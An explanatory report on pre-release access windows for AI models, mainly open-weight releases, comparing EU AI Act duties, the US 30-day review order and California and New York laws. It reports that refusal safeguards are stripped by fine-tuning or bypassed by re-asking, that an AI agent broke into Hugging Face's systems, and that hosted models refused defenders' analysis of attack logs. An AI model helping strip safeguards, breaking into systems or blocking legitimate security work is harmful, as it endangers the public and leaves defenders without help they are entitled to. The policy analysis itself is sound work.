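# Government and Defender Access to AI Models Before Their Weights Are Published

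## What is an access window before a weight release, and why would anyone want one?

An access window is a fixed period before an AI model's release when named outsiders can use or examine it. They may be officials who want to know what the model can do, or defenders who want to find weak points in their own systems before an attacker does. Defenders are the people who maintain widely used software or keep hospitals, power grids and banks running. An access window can apply to any AI model, but it matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can undo such a release.

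### Hosted models and published weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Training is the expensive part. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating that training, and can alter it by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. This usually falls short of "open source" in the older sense. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), many developers who call a model open withhold the training data or some of the code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it.

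A developer can instead host the model, keeping the weights on servers it controls while users send requests over the internet. It can then monitor how people use the model, tighten its filters, close an abuser's account or shut the model down. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that none of this works after the weights are published. De Gregorio (2025) finds in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that a user escapes all the usual security measures (rate limits, access controls, watermarks, monitoring) by running the model on a private machine.

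Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in the weights when someone downloads them. But anyone who can fine-tune the weights can remove it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards removed, including hundreds of gpt-oss, the model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need to fine-tune the model. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model refused only occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Removable safeguards are still of some use because they can deter casual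 misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

Suppose a researcher discovers, the day after a launch, that a model gives usable help with attacks on water treatment plants. The developer of a hosted model can block such requests within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who downloaded the first version can keep using it, and people who want help with such attacks have the most reason to do so.

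Never publishing weights would sacrifice a good deal of value. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Microsoft (2026) also argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and when the company's staff tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial hosted models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it shows that refusals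 can obstruct defenders but not how often they do.

### Why preparation has to come first

When a developer publishes a model's weights, software makers, hospital IT departments and criminal groups all get the model at the same time. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find every flaw that matters, write and test a fix for each, and get the fixes installed on every affected machine. The developer of a hosted model can still help defenders after launch, for instance by reserving the most dangerous capabilities for vetted security teams. A developer can't do this once the weights are public, so any head start for defenders has to come before publication.

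In an access window, someone chooses who can use a model before its weights are published. A delay between announcement and publication does not by itself give defenders a head start. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot could monitor use and ban people during those eleven days, which has some value, but attackers could sign up along with everyone else.

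Commey states precisely what a window for defenders must achieve. Let T<sub>P</sub> be the time at which the chosen defenders finish putting protection in place, T<sub>S</sub> the time at which capable attackers obtain an equivalent model by some other route, and τ the length of the window. Defenders gain an exclusive head start only if

T<sub>P</sub> < min(T<sub>S</sub>, τ).

Defenders must finish their work before the weights come out and before attackers find a substitute through theft, a reseller of access, or a rival's release. A developer that promises a window can't control what other developers publish, and most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

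Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, so defenders who use the hosted ones already get some warning. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag for cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A formal window of a few weeks may therefore add little for a model well behind the frontier. It may still help, because publication removes monitoring and can cut the price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The lag also helps only those defenders who have the better models and use them. The case for a window is strongest when an open-weight release would come close to the frontier, because defenders would otherwise have the least warning.

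### Notification, access, consultation and licensing

People who argue about early access often have different arrangements in mind. Four are worth distinguishing, and the easiest way to do so is by what happens if the authority never replies.

| Instrument | What the developer provides | What the authority can do | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Information about the model | Read it, and prepare | The developer may release |
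| Access | Use of the model for a set period | Test the model | The period ends and the developer may release |
| Consultation | Use of the model, and time to hear comments | Test, comment and ask for changes, but not forbid release | The period ends and the developer may release |
| Licensing | An application for permission | Permit, refuse or set conditions | Release stays unlawful |

One example of notification is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Project Glasswing is an example of access. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, let selected companies use its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their software before the model's wider release. The recipients were private, and no authority had any say. The US executive order of June 2026 comes closest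 to consultation. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* had earlier cited people briefed on the talks, who described a review that would not necessarily include the power to block a release.

Licensing also has an example from the same month. On June 12 the Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The licence was for export, not release, and the models were hosted, but the mechanism is the same because the developer could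 not lawfully proceed without permission.

The last column of the table shows whom delay hurts. Under notification, access or consultation, an agency that is slow or short of staff loses its chance to comment. Under licensing, delay instead holds up the developer, possibly for a long time, even if no one ever decides against the release. A legislature can soften this by treating silence as consent after a deadline. Whether an arrangement is voluntary is a separate matter. A law could require developers to offer a consultation and still leave the decision to publish with them. Conversely, developers may wait for permission that no law requires because they fear what the government might do next. This is de facto licensing, and the wording of a consultation rule does not exclude it.

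### Informing a government and preparing defenders

A government can use an access window to learn what is coming, or defenders can use it to make repairs. Supporters tend to mention both purposes together, but they require different people, amounts of time and kinds of access.

A small group of specialists is enough to inform a government. In the United States, these would come mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. The NSA runs the classified benchmarks under the June 2026 order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). AISI does comparable testing for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Such testers can learn a lot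 in a few weeks. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that laboratories might agree to tests two or three weeks before they deploy a model generally. For an open-weight release, however, testers need deep access. They have to strip the model's safeguards to find out what it can do once somebody else has stripped them, and this takes the weights or at least a way to fine-tune them. OpenAI did this in its own laboratory before it published gpt-oss, training the model to carry out malicious tasks and then measuring the result.

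Preparing defenders is a larger task than producing an assessment, because systems have to be repaired. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times the number it had found with an earlier Claude model. Unlike a hospital, Mozilla writes its own code, employs security engineers and can send updates straight to its users. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, which makes installing every patch disruptive, and that many lack the staff to turn access to a model into protection. Reaching these operators is partly a job for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure.

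Defenders' work takes longer than a test. In the game-theoretic model in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the best period of exclusive defender access is about 168 days. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about damage and the cost of delay, so it is not a guide to what a law should require, but it is several times longer than the weeks under discussion for government testing. Defenders do need less access to the model itself than testers do. Most can work with a hosted version, provided it does not refuse legitimate security work, so the weights can stay with the developer.

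One window will therefore serve both purposes badly unless somebody designs it for both. Secrecy is easier with few recipients, but a defender window that reaches only a few large firms leaves most exposed systems unchanged. The two purposes can also compete for time. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that under the June 2026 order, the government gets access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If the public release date is fixed, a longer government review leaves defenders with fewer days.

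### Who wants a window, and who does not

Supporters see a window as the lightest measure that could still do some good, because the developer only delays publication and still decides whether to publish. Much of their thinking comes from *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), which proposed "differential access". It argues that developers should shape who gets cyber capabilities so that defense gains more than offense, and should put defenders first even when they restrict a model most tightly. A window applies that principle by giving defenders access before everyone else. The *Lawfare* commentary adds a political argument. If a laboratory released a model with strong hacking skills days before an election, losing candidates could blame the model for the result. A short testing period beforehand would make that accusation harder to sustain.

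Others worry that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, a possibility raised in the law firm Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so this worry is more about habit and pressure than the legal text. Some critics also doubt that holding models back helps defenders at all. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they stand to gain from wide and early access to models, including open weights. His argument is weaker for the hospital than for the software company, since it assumes that defenders will adopt the new tools quickly, but it does identify a real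 drawback of a window that admits only some defenders, which is that all the others have to wait.

A third group thinks an access window is too weak a requirement. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish advanced weights only after demonstrating that the release is safe, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some high-stakes fields, weights available only to verified users. On this view, a consultation is inadequate because the developer can still publish after testers report something alarming. Safety is hard to demonstrate, however. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive evaluations had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could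 help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. A government that required proof of safety would, for now, be refusing most powerful open-weight releases, which is the outcome that opponents of licensing fear a window would lead to.

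## What must developers already tell governments before they release a model?

In the European Union and the United States, a developer about to publish a powerful model must give the authorities documents, but no authority automatically receives the model itself. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires the developer of a very large model to notify the European Commission that the model exists, often months before release, and lets the Commission demand the model. The US government had its own reporting requirement for a little over a year. California has since required developers to publish safety information by the day of release, and New York is about to do the same.

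### The European threshold and its clock

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are about as capable as the most advanced models in existence and could do damage across the EU if they failed or were misused. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities while it is still in training, so the Act uses the amount of computation as a stand-in. In the European Commission's online consolidated text, *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

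A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about

6 × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which puts it over the line. The count includes more than the main training run. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also includes later fine-tuning and the work of generating private training data with another model, even data that the developer then throws away. It leaves out the computation spent on safety tests. It also leaves out whatever went into training a "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learned to imitate, a technique called distillation.

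A capable model can therefore stay under the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it has to identify the model itself.

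Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know in advance, because they book the chips for a large training run well ahead of time and know roughly how much computing they have bought. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify it within two weeks. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the computing it uses, and must notify the Commission if the forecast rises above it.

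The timing of notification does not depend on the release date. A company that trains a model for four months and tests it for two would notify about six months before release, while a company that holds a finished model for a year would notify more than a year before release.

The notice contains very little that would help someone prepare for a model's release. The Commission asks for the amount of computation to two significant figures, with an explanation of how the developer arrived at it, and accepts an error of 30 percent either way. It does not ask at this stage what the model can do, when the developer will release it, or whether the weights will be public. A developer has to describe the model's capabilities only if it disputes the classification and argues that the model is not among the most advanced. Planned safeguards do not count towards that argument, and the developer's duties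 continue while the Commission considers it.

A developer also has to give only one notice per model, and the Commission counts everything the developer builds on the same main training run as the same model. On that reading, a later version with much stronger hacking skills would not need a second notice under Article 52.

### What open-source developers are excused from

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, but has to give it to the AI Office only on request. It must also inform companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

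Article 53 excuses free and open-source models from the first two duties, the documentation for the AI Office and the information for other companies. Developers of these models who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and must also license the model so that anyone can use, change and pass it on without paying. A ban on commercial use therefore disqualifies a model, as does a clause that makes companies seek a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. The Commission tolerates narrow restrictions on dangerous uses.

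The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify like other developers. Most of the argument about access windows concerns models near the frontier, and an open licence does not exempt their developers.

Article 55 also requires these developers to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft matters to defenders only until the weights are public.

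The Commission is clear that uploading a model to a public repository counts as "placing on the market", the Act's term for release, and that the duties fall on the developer rather than the site that hosts the files. But the date of placement is when the model first becomes available in the EU in any form. For example, if European customers could use the hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from the day it launched, the model was on the market from that day, and any deadline tied to market placement fell eleven days before the weights came out.

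Most people who alter a published model don't have to report anything to governments. The European Commission treats them as developers only if they change the model significantly, which as a rough test means using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

### What the Code of Practice adds before release

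The AI Act gives little detail on how a developer should show that it has assessed the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice provides more, and developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the "small number of providers of the most advanced models" (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*). Under this chapter, signatories must show the AI Office two documents (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

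The first, the Framework, describes how the company manages risk across all its models. It sets out risk levels, the safeguards each level would require, and the company's estimate of when it will reach a higher level than before. The company must finalize the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company releasing its first such model could therefore meet the deadline by submitting the Framework about a week before release.

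One item in the Framework comes close to requiring consultation. The company must describe whether outsiders, "including governments", influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and if so, by what process. But a company that gives governments no such role can comply by saying so.

The second document, the Model Report, covers the specific model and would be far more useful to anyone preparing for its release. It contains the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It also compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. The company must justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

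The company has to finish this report before it releases the model, but need not send it to the AI Office until the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version. The interim version gives the company's reasons for proceeding and anything that changes the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the test results. With an open-weight release, people might have been downloading the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

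The rules are stricter for updates in one respect, because a company that deliberately changes a model already on the market must complete any new report the change requires before it releases the changed version. The AI Office gets its copy within five business days after that. Releasing the weights of a model that customers could previously use only through the company's servers might count as such a change, because it greatly widens what people can do with the model. Samwald and colleagues do not mention this case. Their examples are further training, new tools and more computing power.

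A developer can decline to sign the Code, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that developers that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### When the Commission can ask for the model itself

The EU AI Act also lets the Commission go beyond the documents developers send it. Article 91 lets it request further documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and the request for access must give reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined.

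In July 2026 the Commission spelled out what such access can include, and it is enough to test an open-weight model properly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, and every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

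Under *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall achieves little once the weights are public, so the interim measures in the July regulation suit an open-weight release better. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order these measures, which include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

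To issue that order, the Commission must find, at least on the face of it, that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that has notified, tested and documented everything could still be in breach, because Article 55 also requires it to mitigate the risks it finds, and the Commission could argue that safeguards anyone can remove do not mitigate much. If that argument succeeded, the EU would have something close to a veto over dangerous open-weight releases, though it would have to justify each use. The developer does not have to apply for permission, and it may release the model if the Commission says nothing.

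It is also unclear when these powers begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a finished but unreleased model is still in development and that the Commission must wait until its release to act. But the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run and expects developers to notify it before training ends. An order to keep a model off the market would also have little point if the Commission could issue it only after release. The Commission's position looks stronger, but its guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final answer.

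The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or fine developers until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

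The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 keeps the same 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and two-week deadline. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

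### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States introduced a similar requirement for national security reasons. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models," meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

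The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defense. Earlier administrations had used the information power mostly to survey supply chains. Critics doubted that it could support an ongoing duty to report on one technology, and no court ever ruled on this.

Companies had to report three things:

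- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the third item covered the results of any tests the company had run for certain dangers, including whether the model could help with biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. An agency would have learned much more from these results than it does from the EU's notice. But the order didn't require companies to give the government access to the model, and none of its requirements were tied to the release date.

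In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have declared any covered training under way or planned within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty to report. The current federal policy, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, asks for voluntary access and requires no report.

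Order 14110 separately called for a study of published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, delivered it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government build the capacity to collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and act if the evidence changed. It did not propose a waiting period before release. An agency can hardly do that monitoring for new models without information from developers, and the only federal requirement to provide it ended six months after the report.

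### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting later fine-tuning, and it makes no exception for open-weight models. By the time a model is released, its developer must post a transparency report on its website with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also have published a framework explaining how they handle such risks.

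State officials therefore learn most of this when everyone else does, including attackers. The one exception is that large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. If a company uses a new model internally before launch, that summary could reach the state before release, although it addresses a different danger from that of publishing the weights.

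New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires a published framework and a transparency report by the time of release. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying themselves and their main owners. The legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban.

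### From a threshold in March to a release in June

Suppose a US company with revenue of several billion dollars has signed the Code of Practice. In January 2027, it reserves chips for a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training starts in late February, passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations on March 1, after about four days, and ends in mid-May. The company publishes the weights in the US and the EU on June 15, without having offered a hosted version first.

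The company knew in January that its model would reach twenty times the European threshold, so its notice was due by mid-February at the latest, before training began. If it had expected to stay below the threshold, the notice period would have started when it crossed the threshold on March 1, and the notice would have been due by the middle of that month. If this is the company's first model in the class, its Framework is due within four weeks of the notice and should reach the AI Office before the end of March. The Model Report is due on June 15, or in early July if the AI Office allows the delay.

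| Regime | What an authority would know by June 15 | Would it hold the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model of this size exists, from mid-February; technical documentation if it asks | Only if the Commission demands access |
| EU Code of Practice | The company's risk Framework, from March; the Model Report or an interim version, on June 15 | No |
| Executive Order 14110, had it survived | Training plans, who holds the weights and how they are guarded, results of red-team tests | No |
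| California's SB 53 | What the company publishes by June 15, and possibly a summary of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | What the company publishes by June 15, and who owns the company | No |

The Commission could change the first row. It would have about four months between the notice and the release, with a finished model to test for roughly the last month. In that month it would have to consult the AI Board, issue a reasoned request and get its evaluators working, so it would have to start planning in the spring. It would also have to ask whether the weights were going to be public, because the February notice would not have included that.

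## How does the US 30-day window work, and why does it leave out open models?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, whereas the EU collects documents about models. The order does not exclude open-weight models, but officials left them out two months later in an unpublished framework they wrote under the order.

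### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, creates the window. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to build a test and design a voluntary framework around it.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official in charge of cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

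A developer can calculate whether its model has crossed the EU's threshold, but it can't do the same with a secret benchmark. Ropes & Gray add that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

Under section 3(b), the framework must let developers do three things:

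- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order leaves the framework to set rules for the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order is vaguer about what happens after the tests. Officials are to share benchmark results with developers "as appropriate", and developers have no duty to respond to them. Whether officials and developers really consult each other therefore depends on the framework or on goodwill.

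Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer plainly covers publishing weights, but it applies only to section 3. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, and it preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to impose export controls on Anthropic.

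### When the 30 days run

The order's 30 days end before public release, when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. The order thus implies two windows before public release, first one for the government and then one for the partners. News reports often describe the 30 days as running up to public release instead. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), for example, says developers may submit models "up to 30 days ahead of their public release".

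Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on October 30 and give its partners access three weeks earlier, on October 9. If the government uses its full 30 days, it gets the model on September 9, 51 days before launch. On the common reading, the government would get it on September 30, and the partners' three weeks would fall within the same 30 days. The government would then have nine days with the model before the partners got it.

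The order caps only the government's window. It sets no minimum for the partners' window, so a developer could give partners the model the day before launch. It also doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered, and the developer needs that decision to know whether the 30-day window applies.

The August framework may have changed the timing. According to an account on Techdirt, the White House tests the submitted models and shares them with agencies and corporate partners. This could all happen within a single 30-day period, but only people who have read the framework can know whether it does.

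### How 90 days became 30

The idea was circulating by early May. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without being able to block them, and the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans.

The version of the order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 allowed the government up to 90 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former "AI czar", raised concerns. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days. BGR, a lobbying firm, found few other substantive changes. Its managing director, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry and thought Sacks had otherwise mostly delayed the order.

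The industry had good reason to care how long the review lasted, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. A 90-day review could have taken up between two-fifths and three-quarters of a closed developer's lead, unless the developer ran its own tests at the same time. A 30-day review would take up at most a quarter. The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and the figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long testing or repair takes.

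### The clearinghouse and the rural hospital

Section 2 of the order deals with repairing systems, and neither of its two main provisions for defenders depends on the 30-day window.

Under Section 2(d), the Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its first job is to coordinate the search for software flaws. If ten companies use similar models to search the same widely used software, they will find many of the same flaws and send its maintainers ten sets of reports. A clearinghouse can divide up the searching, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This work doesn't require a closed model, and defenders could bring the clearinghouse flaws they found with an open-weight one. It is therefore the part of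 the order most likely to help after an open release.

Section 2(c)(iii) concerns defenders with fewer resources. It requires CISA to issue directives or guidance that make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The provision doesn't promise access before public release. A rural hospital might receive a model early if it were chosen as a trusted partner under section 3, but help that arrived months after launch would still satisfy section 2.

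The order also provides no money to help the hospital use what it receives. Under Section 2(e), the White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Such tools might eventually reach the hospital, but its staff would still have to install the patches.

### What companies heard in August

On August 4, the White House showed the finished framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Public knowledge of it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. The most detailed account, Axios' *Scoop*, differs from the order in several ways.

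| | Executive Order 14409 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who handles them | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Condition of the model | No requirement | As close to public release as possible |
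| Protection during review | General conditions, with details to follow | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Open models | No mention | Outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on them after release |

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that companies and the White House might therefore disagree about which models the review covers, although it very probably covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

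"State-of-the-art" also differs from the test in the order, which uses a threshold for hacking ability. Unless someone changes that threshold, any model that reaches it is covered, even if other models reached it earlier. Whether a model is state-of-the-art depends on how it compares with others, so it can stop qualifying when a better one appears. But a hospital's exposure depends on what a model can do to its systems, even if another model can do more.

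It is unclear whose employees would face limits on access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the reports to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. That would be a significant restriction, since companies often use unreleased models internally. But the order calls for protection against "insider-risk" when the government receives a model, so the limits may apply to government employees instead.

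Asking for nearly finished models lets testers learn more about the product people will use. But it also leaves the developer less time to change the model, and a review that starts late is more likely to delay the launch.

### The releases that nobody can undo

Reportedly, the only US window now in operation covers hosted models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after launch, but not open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo.

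Leaving open models out does less harm while they are well behind closed models, because defenders can use the better closed models first. But that head start doesn't help against flaws that the closed models missed.

The exclusion also depends on the developer's plans, which can change. Before release, every model's weights are secret, so only those plans distinguish an "open" model from a "closed" one. A company could put a model through review as a closed product, host it for three months and then publish the weights. Officials would have tested the model, but perhaps not with its safeguards removed, which users could do once the weights were public. Another company could skip the review because it planned to publish, then decide to keep the weights private. The published accounts don't explain how the framework would treat either case.

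The clause about open models applies only "once they've been released." It means the framework gives no basis for restricting people who have already downloaded a model or companies that build on one. It doesn't rule out a request to see the next model before publication.

### Why open models are outside

The White House has not published a reason for excluding open models. Proposed explanations range from reported facts that might account for the exclusion to guesses about motive.

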